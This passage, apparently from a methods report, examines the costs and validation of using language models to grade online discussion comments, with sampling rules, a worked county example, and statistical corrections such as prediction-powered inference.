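Five runs cost five times as much as one, which raises the middle case for Fable 5.2 from $0.90 to $4.48. Grading the discussion once with each of the three current models costs $0.98, 8 cents more than one run of Fable 5.2. Different models are more likely than repeated runs of one model to make different mistakes, so those 8 cents are probably better spent than the $3.58 for four more runs of Fable 5.2.

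Five runs of all three models cost $4.88, about a third of the price of one human rater. With 500 tokens of private reasoning per request, the same runs cost about $22, which is more than one human rater at the Stanford rates but about half the price of three. Combining many runs of a leading model that reasons at length can therefore cost more than hiring one person.

### The claim of a thirtyfold saving

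*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) gives the best-known early figure for the saving. The study compared GPT-3.5 with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, at labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles. Each label from the model cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the cost of a crowd worker's label. The model was also more accurate on most tasks, by about 25 percentage points on average.

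A thirtyfold saving implies that a crowd worker's label cost about 9 cents. The Stanford estimate is almost the same, at 8.9 cents per human score. The saving there was only about fivefold because GPT-4 cost 1.9 cents per score, more than six times GPT-3.5's cost per label. GPT-4 was a more expensive model, and it had to read the earlier discussion as well as the text to grade. At current prices without private reasoning, the same calculation gives a saving of about 16 times for Fable 5.2 and more than 1,000 times for Haiku 5.5, so no single ratio is of much use for planning.

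The accuracy result is also narrower than the title suggests. The model sorted texts into categories, such as whether a tweet was about content moderation or what position it took on a US law, but did not rate their quality. Gilardi and colleagues measured accuracy against labels from trained students and counted only texts on which two students agreed, which removes the hardest cases. Even so, when the model had to choose whether tweets from 2023 were relevant or irrelevant, it was right only 59% of the time. The researchers blame the prompt, which gave no examples of tweets about the suspension of particular users.

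Later studies confirm that models can do such labelling but suggest that their advantage is less general. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes one in which GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on one of three yes-or-no tasks and matched them on the other two, even though the researchers had given it worked explanations. In another, GPT-4 outperformed human annotators at labelling political tweets. None of these tasks is close to grading argument quality, which models of the GPT-3.5 generation did poorly in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The thirtyfold saving is good evidence about the price of simple labels in 2023, but not about how accurate models are on a harder task.

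Gilardi and colleagues could measure the model's accuracy only because trained students had already labelled the texts, mostly for an earlier study. Neither the price comparison nor the Stanford estimate includes the cost of such labelling.

### The cost of testing the model

Suppose an organiser has three people each rate 200 contributions on four criteria before relying on a model. At 20 seconds per criterion and $16 an hour, this takes 13 hours and 20 minutes and costs $213. In the Stanford researchers' test, eight people each scored 30 contributions on four criteria, which would cost about $85 at these rates. GPT-4's scores for the same contributions cost about $2.30.

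The organiser recovers the $213 spent on the test by saving on human raters later. In 2024, grading a discussion cost $3.07 with GPT-4 and $14.22 with one rater, a saving of $11.15, so the organiser recovered the money after 20 discussions. Compared with three raters, GPT-4 saved $39.59 per discussion, which covered the test after 6. The fair comparison is with the number of people whose combined accuracy the model matches. GPT-4 was more accurate than pairs of raters on three of the four criteria, and compared with two raters, the savings covered the test after 9 discussions.

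A cheaper model hardly changes these numbers. Fable 5.2 without private reasoning recovers the cost of the test after 17 discussions if it replaces one human rater, and after 6 if it replaces three. Even a free model would need 15 and 5 discussions, because the test uses 600 human ratings (200 contributions, each rated three times) and each discussion saves only 40 ratings with one rater or 120 with three.

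The cost of the people matters more only if the test uses slower or more expensive work than the ratings it replaces. The next table uses Fable 5.2 at $0.90 per discussion.

| Assumption | Cost of the test | Discussions to recover it, against one rater | Against three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 an hour, 80 seconds per contribution | $213 | 17 | 6 |
| $40 an hour for trained coders, in the test and in the work the model replaces | $533 | 16 | 6 |
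| $40 an hour in the test, $16 in the work the model replaces | $533 | 41 | 13 |
| $16 an hour, but 3 minutes per contribution in the test | $480 | 37 | 12 |

If trained coders would otherwise have graded everything, their higher wages raise the cost of the test and the saving by the same factor, so the break-even point barely moves. If a student assistant on the minimum wage would have done the grading, a test by trained coders takes more than twice as long to pay off. The last row is probably the most realistic for a random sample of contributions.

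All these figures assume a single test. If the organiser repeats the whole test regularly, the model saves money only when at least the break-even number of discussions take place between tests. A town that holds ten discussions a year and has three people rate 200 new contributions for an annual test would spend about $222 a year on the test and Fable 5.2. That is more than the $142 it would pay one person to rate everything, but less than the $427 it would pay three.

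Repeating a test does not always require new human ratings. If only the model changes, the new one can grade the same 200 contributions, which costs $4.48 with Fable 5.2. New ratings are necessary if the codebook changes, or if the new discussions are so different that the old contributions no longer represent them. The individual human ratings, the contributions and the codebook are therefore worth keeping long after the first report.

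### Which part of the budget is largest

For most organisers, human ratings are now by far the largest direct cost. Grading 20 discussions with Fable 5.2 costs about $18, so a $213 test with human ratings makes up 92% of the total. With Haiku 5.5, the share is over 99%. Paying someone to write the prompt and check the output may cost more than either, since an eight-hour day at $40 an hour comes to $320.

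A very large event graded by a leading model that reasons at length is an exception. "Shaping Our Future" had 6,232 contributions. At the Stanford rates, one human rater would take about 139 hours to grade them and cost $2,216.

| Grading 6,232 contributions once | Without private reasoning | With 500 tokens of private reasoning per request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $140 | $638 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $2 | $8 |

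Grading more than about 2,100 contributions using Fable 5.2 with private reasoning costs more than the $213 test. Choosing Haiku 5.5 for this event would save $630, enough for three people to rate nearly 600 more contributions at the same rates. The test can show whether Haiku 5.5 grades well enough. Once people have rated the 200 contributions, grading them with all three current models costs less than $5 without private reasoning, so an organiser can compare the models before paying for the most expensive one.

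## Why and how people should check a sample of the scores

Human ratings are usually the largest direct cost of model grading, so an organiser needs a good reason to keep paying for them once a model has passed a test. One reason is the unpredictability that worried the Stanford researchers.

### Why one successful test is not enough

A model that does well on one discussion may do badly on another. Bhatia and Sukthankar (2024), in *Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs*, had Mixtral, an older open-weight model, moderate five discussions from Polis, a platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. They compared the model's decisions to accept or reject each statement with those of human moderators. With the same simple prompt, the F1 score was 0.33 on a discussion of biodiversity in New Zealand but 0.10 on one about taxes, although the same two organisations had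 run both. Asking the model to analyse and reason about each statement before deciding lowered F1 to 0.25 on biodiversity but raised it to 0.26 on taxes, so an organiser who chose the prompt based on the first discussion would have chosen the worse one for the second.

This is moderation rather than quality grading. Part of the gap may come from F1 itself, which depends on how many statements the moderators rejected. That doesn't explain why the prompts swapped ranks, but chance might, because the discussions were small.

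A grader may also be used on a different kind of text from the kind it was trained on. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) used AQuA, the German classifier, to score 1,320 discussions among language models. They averaged 2.94, compared with 2.98 for the people at Europolis, and the paper takes this as evidence that the models' discussions meet procedural standards about as well as human ones. But AQuA was trained on Facebook comments written by people. The models may have deliberated well, or their fluent prose may just contain wording that AQuA scores highly. Someone has to read a sample of the discussions to find out which.

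Running the grader repeatedly can't replace a human check of its scores, yet researchers often skip that check. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers on labelling text with language models in social science, and a large fraction of them recommended the method without rigorous validation.

Finally, someone has to be accountable for scores that affect participants. Bhatia and Sukthankar point out that participants on Polis can still vote down a bad statement that a moderator lets through, but hardly anyone will see a good one that a moderator rejects. Similarly, hardly anyone will see a good comment that a low score pushes down the page. If its author complains, the organiser should have a person reread the comment, and should be able to say how often the model makes that kind of mistake, which only human ratings can show.

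### If the model is more accurate than one person

In the Stanford test, GPT-4's rating was usually closer to the reference rating than a single human rater's was. One person should not overrule such a model, because when the two disagree, the person would be wrong more often.

Suppose a model's scores on a 1-to-5 scale are exactly right, and each rater's errors follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, about the level in the Stanford test. The table shows how many of these correct scores would look wrong by at least 1.5 points.

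| Human rating used for the check | Correct scores that look wrong |
|---|---|
| One person | 13% |
| Average of two people | 3% |
| Average of three people | 1% |

A check that has to identify wrong scores therefore needs the average of two or three people.

Systematic errors are easier to detect than individual mistakes. If the model's errors have a variance of 0.45 and one person's have a variance of 1, and the two are independent, the difference between their scores has a variance of 1.45. Over 100 contributions, the average difference has a standard error of √(1.45 / 100), or 0.12 points. That is precise enough to show that the model scores half a point too low, even though each human rating is unreliable. The ratings should come from several people, because a single strict rater could make the model's scores look too high.

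If people give 300 ratings in total, rating 300 contributions once each would measure this shift slightly more precisely than rating 100 contributions three times each (standard errors of 0.07 and 0.09). But three ratings per contribution are usually the better choice, because single ratings can't show which scores are wrong or how much people disagree.

### If a second model could do the checking

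Models often make the same mistakes, so a second model would cost almost nothing but could miss errors in the first model's scores. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this overlap on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When a model marked other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes it would also have made.

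Models can also make the same mistakes when they grade texts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 84 scores that Jev, a fast classifier, had got wrong with high confidence on material such as essays and dialogues. Three language models scored the same texts and repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 cases (96%). If their errors had been independent, they would have repeated about 50%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated 95%. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, however, because people disagreed on 62 of the 72 texts that had several human raters.

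Checking one model against another misses the errors they share. Suppose two models judge whether each of 1,000 comments gives a reason, and each model is wrong about 100 of them. If 80 of those mistakes are the same, the models agree on those 80 comments, and comparing their answers won't reveal the errors.

| | Comments |
|---|---|
| Both models right | 880 |
| Only the first model wrong | 20 |
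| Only the second model wrong | 20 |
| Both models wrong | 80 |

The models agree on 96% of the comments, but 80 of the first model's 100 mistakes are among those comments. An organiser who read only the 40 disagreements would correct the other 20 mistakes and miss these 80.

Disagreements between models are still useful for finding unclear cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-coding tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models and three doctoral students. On the tasks that people coded more consistently, two randomly chosen models disagreed about 8% of the time when the students were unanimous and about 27% when the students were split. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people code a small random sample first, then review texts on which the models disagree. The random sample is necessary because reviewing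 only the disagreements would miss errors the models share.

### Whether the people are right

Nakamura and colleagues also argue that when a model disagrees with a human label, the human label should not automatically be treated as correct. On the seven tasks that people coded more consistently, the students had an average alpha of 0.61 with each other. Every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. The students had no training or practice round, so a trained team would probably have set a higher standard.

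Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Agreement Is Not Quality*. They had three trained people and five models use a 72-item codebook to label teachers' messages to an AI system. An expert then compared the sets of labels in pairs, without knowing the source of each. When the expert had a preference between a person's labels and a model's, they chose the person's 51.5% of the time, which is no better than chance.

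Despite the overall tie, the results differed greatly between items. On "tiered scaffolding" (adapting a task to pupils at different levels), the expert supported 86% of people's disputed labels but only 27% of the models'. On English language skills, the expert supported 30% of people's disputed labels and 61% of the models'. The human coders had agreed with each other fairly well on this item, but they had apparently all applied the label too narrowly. These percentages are rough because the study used only one expert and half of the items had 18 or fewer disputed cases.

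An organiser should therefore investigate any large gap between the model's score and the human average. Another person can choose between the two scores without knowing which is the model's. If people often disagree with each other as well, the codebook probably needs revising. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the rules for one task, agreement among the students (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

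Human ratings are still necessary. Liu and colleagues needed them to find out which labels the models applied well and which badly.

### Averages and highlighted comments

The check should be stricter when the scores will be used to rank comments than when they will be averaged, because random errors largely cancel out in an average. If a model's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average of 1,000 scores will typically be off by about 0.02 points. But if one comment is half a point better than another, the same model will rank them in the wrong order 28% of the time.

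*Supporting Online Discussions* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source module for the participation platform adhocracy+ that calculates an AQuA score for each new comment. The module moves the three highest-scoring comments to the top of the discussion, provided they exceed a threshold set by the organiser, colours them light green and labels them "top comment". All other comments follow in chronological order. The idea came from the *New York Times*, where an observational study had linked editors' picks to better discussions.

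Small scoring errors can change which comments the module picks. AQuA's formula subtracts 0.34 points for clear sarcasm, but its sarcasm detector has an F1 of only 0.48. When Behrendt and colleagues scored the Europolis transcripts, the contributions ranked first and third were 0.03 points apart. One undetected sarcastic remark could easily have displaced a better contribution from the top three.

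The researchers tested the module in July 2024 with people from a German survey panel. Participants spent ten days discussing in small groups whether Germany should legalise active euthanasia or further restrict alcohol sales. Some groups saw the comments that AQuA had picked, others saw three random comments with the same label, and a control group saw no top comments. The experiment had 1,356 participants, including further groups that tested a different module. All ratings in the table use a scale from 1 to 7.

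| | Picked by AQuA | Picked at random | No top comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed that the platform marked top comments | 5.81 | 5.90 | 3.05 |
| Comments written per person | 9.40 | 9.58 | 9.16 |
| Satisfaction with the discussion | 5.71 | 5.63 | 5.63 |
| Perceived rationality | 5.67 | 5.49 | 5.51 |
| Perceived civility | 6.84 | 6.83 | 6.77 |

People noticed the labels, but the groups did not differ significantly on any of the other measures. The gap in perceived rationality between AQuA's picks and random ones was 0.18 points, or about two standard errors, which would be barely significant in a single planned comparison. The researchers report that some comparisons of this kind favour the AI-supported modules, but they had not planned these comparisons, so the evidence is weak. An early analysis of the comments suggested that discussions of euthanasia were better with top comments, but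 again it did not seem to matter whether those comments were picked by AQuA or at random.

The experiment does not show that AQuA picks comments badly. Readers may pay little attention to top comments, in which case even perfect picks would have had no effect. The study does not report a direct test, which would mix the highlighted comments with random ones and ask people to rate them all without seeing the labels.

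It is safer to have the model shortlist perhaps ten comments and let a person choose three. KOSMO, an earlier project on the same platform, worked similarly. Its models flagged uncivil and engaging comments on a dashboard, and human moderators decided what to do about them. Reading ten comments takes a few minutes, but it will not reveal good comments that the model left off the shortlist, so the organiser also needs to read a random sample of the rest.

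### Why raters should not see the model's score first

One way to check a model's scores is to show them to people and ask them to correct any mistakes. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this approach in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. Their main material was 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about vaccine decisions and community support during the pandemic. Five online workers labelled each excerpt with themes from a codebook of 20 labels. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested. The experiment involved 410 people across all conditions.

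| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also gave | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also gave | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with people's majority labels as the standard | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

GPT-4's labels were the same in every condition, so its F1 score rose only because the human labels changed. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this change. People who saw the suggestions took longer, although part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They also felt more confident in their answers.

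GPT-4's suggestions also changed what a researcher would have concluded about the conversations. People working without the suggestions found only four excerpts in which somebody based a vaccine decision on data. With the suggestions they found 19, so a motive that had seemed rare now appeared to be one of the most common.

Some suggestions may have pointed people to themes they had overlooked, so the assisted labels are not necessarily worse. But people who have seen the model's answer can no longer test it independently. The participants were crowd workers who labelled themes, and Schroeder and colleagues note that experts may be harder to influence. Since blind rating costs nothing extra, there is little reason to show people the model's answer before they rate.

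For blind rating, raters should have the same codebook and earlier comments as the model, but not its scores or reasons. They should see the comments in random order, without authors' names or any sign of why a comment is in the sample. They should not discuss the comments until everyone has finished.

### Drawing the sample

A program should draw the main sample at random from everything the model was supposed to grade, including comments it refused to score. People can't estimate an error rate from comments that somebody happened to notice or that participants complained about.

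A random sample will contain few comments from small groups. If 5% of comments come from people writing in a second language, a sample of 200 will include about ten of them, too few to reliably compare model and human scores for that group. The organiser should draw extra comments at random from small groups. If the differences between model and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the organiser could use 50 comments from each of two groups to estimate the gap between the groups' average differences to within about 0.3 points, or 100 from each to estimate it to within about 0.2.

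Extra comments with very high or very low scores are also worth checking because they influence rankings most, and so are comments on which two models disagree. The overall error rate must exclude these extra comments because they are not typical.

Organisers can use a model's stated confidence to choose which comments to review, but Liu and colleagues found that this works only for some models. People agreed with 17% of the labels in Claude Opus 4.8's lowest confidence band and 83% of those in its highest. Gemini 3.5 Flash's confidence was almost uninformative below 0.9. GPT-4o never reported a value above 0.9, so a cut-off of 0.9 would have sent all its labels to a person.

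### How many comments to check

Even if people find no serious errors in a sample, some of the other scores may be seriously wrong. When a share p of all scores is seriously wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.03 and n = 100, this is 0.97^100, or about 5%. So if people check 100 scores and find no serious errors, the full set could still have an error rate of about 3%. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate after finding no serious errors in a sample of n is 3 / n.

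When errors do turn up, the sample has to be large enough to estimate how common they are. The number of comments needed for a margin of error d, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For a rate of 10% and a margin of 4 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0016, or about 216.

| Aim | Comments to check |
|---|---|
| Rule out a rate above 5%, if no errors appear | 59 |
| Rule out a rate above 3%, if no errors appear | 99 |
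| Rule out a rate above 1%, if no errors appear | 299 |
| Estimate a rate of about 10% to within 5 points | 138 |
| Estimate a rate of about 10% to within 4 points | 216 |
| Estimate a rate of about 10% to within 2 points | 864 |

The required sample size hardly depends on the number of comments unless the event is small. An event with 100,000 comments needs the same sample of 216 as one with 10,000. For a forum with N comments, the organiser can divide the sample size n by 1 + (n − 1) / N, which reduces 216 to 126 when N is 300. For a forum that small, having people rate every comment may be simpler.

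### Setting the thresholds first

Before anyone rates a comment, the organiser should write down what counts as a serious error and which results would lead them to stop using a criterion. Otherwise they could too easily decide afterwards that a disappointing figure is good enough.

A cut-off for selecting top comments, like a prompt, needs to be tested on human-rated comments that weren't used to choose it. In AQuA's evaluation, researchers used its scores to predict which of 1,121 news comments people had called constructive, and reported an F1 of 0.82 with a cut-off of 2.3. They had chosen that cut-off because it performed best on those same comments, so the F1 probably overstates how well it would work on others.

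People have to judge how many errors are acceptable based on how they will use the scores. A researcher who only reports averages might accept serious errors in 10% of scores if those errors raise and lower scores equally, but an organiser who publishes individual scores should probably accept far fewer.

### A complete check of an invented event

A county runs an online discussion about its bus network and receives 8,000 comments, 800 of them from people who said at registration that they were writing in a second language. A model has scored every comment from 0 to 3 on justification, civility and response to other participants. The county wants to publish averages, compare groups of participants and highlight well-justified comments.

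The county defines a serious error as a model score at least 1.5 points from the average of three human raters, and sets these rules:

- It will publish averages for a criterion only if the human raters' alpha is at least 0.40 and the whole 95% interval for the rate of serious errors is below 15%. With 216 comments, an observed rate of 10% would just pass.
- It will compare groups only if the model treats them alike. The gap is the model's average difference from people on second-language comments minus its average difference on the others, and the whole 95% interval for it must lie between −0.30 and +0.30.
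- It will highlight comments automatically only if, out of 30 comments that the model gave a 3 for justification, people give no more than three an average below 2.

A program draws 216 comments at random, of which 22 are by second-language writers. It then draws 78 more from that group, to make 100, and 30 more from the comments that scored 3 for justification. Three people rate all 324 without seeing the model's scores. At three minutes per comment, this takes about 49 hours in total and costs $778 at $16 an hour.

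| | Justification | Civility | Response to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters' alpha | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Model's average difference from people | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.60 |
| Serious errors in the random sample | 13 of 216 (6%) | 3 of 216 (1%) | 41 of 216 (19%) |
| 95% interval for the error rate | 4% to 10% | 0.5% to 4% | 14% to 25% |
| Gap for second-language writers | −0.06 | −0.45 | −0.10 |
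| 95% interval for the gap | −0.25 to +0.13 | −0.59 to −0.31 | −0.34 to +0.14 |

The "response to others" criterion fails, and the county stops using it. The raters agreed with each other reasonably well, so people can apply the criterion even though the model can't. A fourth person then reviews the 41 serious errors, choosing between the model's score and the human score without knowing which is which, and prefers the model's in five cases. The remaining 36 errors are still 17% of the sample, with an interval of 12% to 22%, so the criterion would fail anyway.

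In most of the 36 cases, the comment answered someone who had written much earlier in the thread, but the prompt included only the last three comments. The county puts the whole thread in the prompt and grades all 8,000 comments again. It can use the existing human ratings to see whether the change helped, but it needs a new random sample for the final test because it used the old one to choose the change. The county publishes no figure for the criterion until the scores pass that test.

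Civility has the fewest serious errors but the largest gap between groups. The raters look at the affected comments and find that the model has marked down blunt phrases such as "You must change this bus" as rude. Under its rules, the county may publish the overall average for civility, but it can't compare second-language writers with other people. It should also avoid comparing districts on civility if some have many more second-language writers than others.

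Justification passes both tests, so the county can publish its averages and compare the groups. But people gave 9 of the 30 top-scored comments an average below 2, three times as many as the rule allows. The model often counted the same reason twice when a writer had repeated it in different words. In the random sample, 5 of the 12 comments that people rated most highly did not get a 3 from the model. The county therefore has a moderator choose which comments to highlight, drawing on the model's shortlist and adding good ones that participants suggest.

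### When to repeat the check

The county should check a sample of the scores again whenever the model, prompt, topic or language changes. If only the model or prompt has changed, it can reuse the existing human ratings, unless somebody used them to write the new prompt. It needs new human ratings for a new topic or language.

A repeat check can be smaller than the first if its purpose is to detect a large change. Suppose the county discusses cycle lanes next, has people rate 100 random comments for justification, and decides in advance to run a full check if it finds 12 or more serious errors. If the true error rate is still 6%, the chance of triggering a full check is about 2%. If the rate has risen to 19%, the error rate at which the scores for response to others failed, the chance is more than 95%.

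## Using human ratings to correct averages and comparisons

In the county's check, the model scored justification 0.20 points lower than people did. The county can add 0.20 to the model's average before publishing it, and can use the ratings it has already paid for to calculate how precise the corrected average is.

### Correcting an average

The corrected average is a sum:

corrected average = model's average over all N contributions + average of (human rating − model score) over the n checked contributions

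Its uncertainty comes from the same two sources:

variance = Var(model) / N + Var(human − model) / n

GPT-4's justification scores in the Stanford test averaged 2.50, which was 0.64 below the average human score. Suppose GPT-4 had the same average over all 6,232 contributions to "Shaping Our Future", and people rated a random 200 of them and found the same difference. The corrected average would be 2.50 + 0.64 = 3.14. If the differences between human and model scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, the checked sample adds 1.0² / 200 = 0.005 to the variance of the corrected average. GPT-4's own scores had a standard deviation of 1.36 across three events, so they add 1.36² / 6,232 = 0.0003. The 95% margin is 1.96 × √0.0053 = 0.14, so the organiser would report 3.14 ± 0.14.

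Without the correction, the same organiser would have reported 2.50 ± 0.03. This interval is much narrower but far from the human average, because grading more contributions reduces only the random error.

The standard deviation of 1.0 is a reasonable assumption. The published interval for the 0.64 implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 for the differences between GPT-4 and the average of eight raters. The standard deviation rises to about 1.0 with an average of three raters, which is noisier, and to about 1.3 with a single rating.

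Survey statisticians have long used this correction, which they call the "difference estimator". *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other results. The method is valid however the model works and however accurate it is, as long as the checked contributions are typical of the rest, which random sampling ensures, and nobody used the checked ratings to build the model.

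If an organiser uses some of the 200 ratings to refine the prompt, or includes them in it as examples, the second assumption no longer holds and the correction will probably be too small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also explains that predictions that depend on the checked data can make the result invalid, whereas poor predictions only fail to improve its precision.

### When the model adds anything

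People's ratings of the 200 contributions already give an average by themselves, with a variance of Var(human) / n. If those ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, the human-only average is also accurate to ±0.14, and the model has contributed nothing. The correction is worthwhile only if the differences between human and model scores vary less than the human ratings do. When N is large, this requires

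correlation between model and human scores > SD(model) / (2 × SD(human))

If the model's and people's scores are equally spread out, their correlation must exceed 0.5 for the corrected average to be more precise than one based on human ratings alone. With standard deviations of 1.36 for the model and 1.0 for people, the correlation must exceed 0.68.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the model's scores an adjustable weight w:

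corrected average = H + w × (M − m)

H is the average human rating on the checked sample, and m and M are the model's average ratings on that sample and on all contributions. A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and 0 gives the human-only average. When the checked sample is a small fraction of all contributions, the best weight is about the correlation between human and model ratings times SD(human) / SD(model). The table shows the 95% margins for 200 checked contributions out of 6,232, using the same two standard deviations.

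| Correlation between model and human scores | Human ratings alone | Plain correction | Correction with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | ±0.14 | ±0.20 | ±0.13 |
| 0.6 | ±0.14 | ±0.16 | ±0.11 |
| 0.8 | ±0.14 | ±0.12 | ±0.09 |
| 0.9 | ±0.14 | ±0.09 | ±0.06 |

The weighted version is essentially never worse than human ratings alone, according to its designers. This is less certain with a sample of only a few dozen, because the organiser has to estimate the best weight from the same ratings.

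*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a simple planning rule: the number of human ratings needed falls by roughly the square of the correlation between model and human ratings. A correlation of 0.7 halves the number, but on a criterion that models grade poorly, most of the information in a corrected average still comes from people. In Stolwijk and colleagues' study of television news comments, the models' estimated correlations with human codes were only 0.30 to 0.41 for rationality, which would save 9% to 17% of the ratings. The correlations for incivility were 0.50 to 0.57, which would save 25% to 32%.

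### Samples that are not evenly drawn

The county had people rate extra comments by second-language writers. Leaving aside the extra top-scoring comments, these writers wrote about a third of the rated comments (100 of 294) but only a tenth of all comments. The model's civility scores were nearly half a point too low for them and almost exactly right for everyone else. A simple average of the 294 differences between human and model scores would therefore add 0.16 points to the county's civility score, when the right correction is 0.05.

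Design-based supervised learning (DSL) allows for such uneven samples. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, assume only that the researcher knows each text's chance of selection for human rating, and that this chance is never zero. A statistical model first learns to predict the human rating from the language model's score and anything else known about the text, such as its length. Each text then gets a corrected score:

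- If nobody rated it, the corrected score is the prediction.
- If somebody did, the corrected score is the prediction + (human rating − prediction) / chance of selection.

An ordinary comment in the county's forum had a 2.7% chance of being selected for human rating, so each rated one represents about 37 comments. If the prediction is 1 and people give a 2, the corrected score is 1 + (2 − 1) / 0.027, or about 38 on a scale that ends at 3. Corrected scores give correct averages and regression results, but they are meaningless as grades for individual comments and therefore useless for choosing which comments to highlight.

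DSL divides the rated texts into several parts and makes the predictions for each part with a model trained on the others, so that the predictions are independent of the ratings that correct them. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) developed a related method for people who train their own classifier on the human ratings. This method gave more precise results than setting some of the ratings aside for training.

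Egami and colleagues show that even accurate labels can produce misleading results. In a simulation where the labels were 90% accurate, 95% confidence intervals from a regression contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested their correction method, DSL, on real texts, using 100 human labels per dataset. On a misinformation task, estimates of the share of misleading texts from a model with 78% accuracy were off by 9 percentage points. DSL removed this bias, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a toxicity task, where the model's accuracy was only 57%, the typical errors were 4.9 and 5.0 points, so adding the model's labels barely reduced the error.

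*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared DSL with prediction-powered inference. DSL often gave better estimates, but its performance varied more across datasets. Both methods generally gave better estimates than the same number of expert labels used alone. On one misinformation dataset, however, DSL did worse than expert labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers could not establish why. An organiser should therefore also calculate the estimate from human labels alone and investigate any large gap between it and the corrected estimate.

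### Corrections that copy the raters' mistakes

All these methods move the model's results towards the human standard, whether or not that standard is right. If GPT-4 scored justification lower only because it applied the Stanford criterion more literally than the human raters did, the "corrected" 3.14 is a good estimate of the score the raters would have given the whole event, but a poor estimate of how often participants gave examples.

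One remedy is to have an expert review some of the human ratings. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) use the expert's decisions to correct the ordinary raters' ratings, then use the corrected ratings to correct the model's. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's decisions, provided the ordinary ratings contained useful information. The expert can concentrate on cases where raters disagreed but must also review a random share of the rest, because raters sometimes agree on a mistake.

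*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction that combines several imperfect measurements and needs no trusted human labels. This could help where such labels are too expensive, but without them a researcher has to make assumptions about how the measurements' errors are related. Using several language models to measure argument quality would be risky here, because they often make the same mistakes.

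### Comparing two groups

A researcher who only wants to compare two groups might hope that the model's errors cancel out. They do so only if they are equal:

difference in model scores = true difference + (model's shift in group A − model's shift in group B)

If GPT-4 scores both groups 0.64 points too low, the comparison between them is unaffected, but if it scores one group 0.64 too low and the other 0.54 too low, it adds a spurious difference of 0.10.

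The solution is to correct each group's average with human ratings from that group. Suppose the county's rules, which ruled out comparing raw civility scores, had allowed comparing corrected ones, and the model's average for second-language writers was 0.50 points below everyone else's. In the check, the model marked these writers down by an extra 0.45 points, with a margin of 0.14. The corrected gap is therefore 0.05 points, so the model apparently created most of the difference. The true average for second-language writers could be anywhere from 0.19 points below everyone else's to 0.09 above.

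Using one correction for both groups saves ratings but can be worse than no correction. With a yes-or-no criterion, such as whether a comment gives a reason, the usual formula is

corrected share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the proportion of reason-giving comments that the model flags, and specificity is the proportion of other comments that it leaves unflagged. Suppose 40% of comments in each group give a reason, and specificity is 0.90 for both groups, but sensitivity is 0.80 for group A and 0.60 for group B. The table shows what happens if the researcher uses group A's error rates to correct both groups.

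| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share that gives a reason | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Share the model flags | 38% | 30% | 8 points |
| After the shared correction | 40% | 29% | 11 points |

The correction divides by 0.70, which enlarges the false difference. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a corrected estimate that stays valid when the new texts differ from the checked ones, assuming the judge's errors do not depend on those differences. This would let an organiser reuse old ratings for a new discussion, but the assumption can fail badly.

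*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example that compares two AI systems instead of two groups of people. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. A judge model, Mistral Large, marked their answers and put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference by a wide margin. Correcting each system separately with the PPI++ method put Gemma about 15 points ahead, which is the right direction but too large. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and no correction makes up for a judge that poor. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each group beside any corrected comparison.

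### Prompts to speak on the Stanford platform

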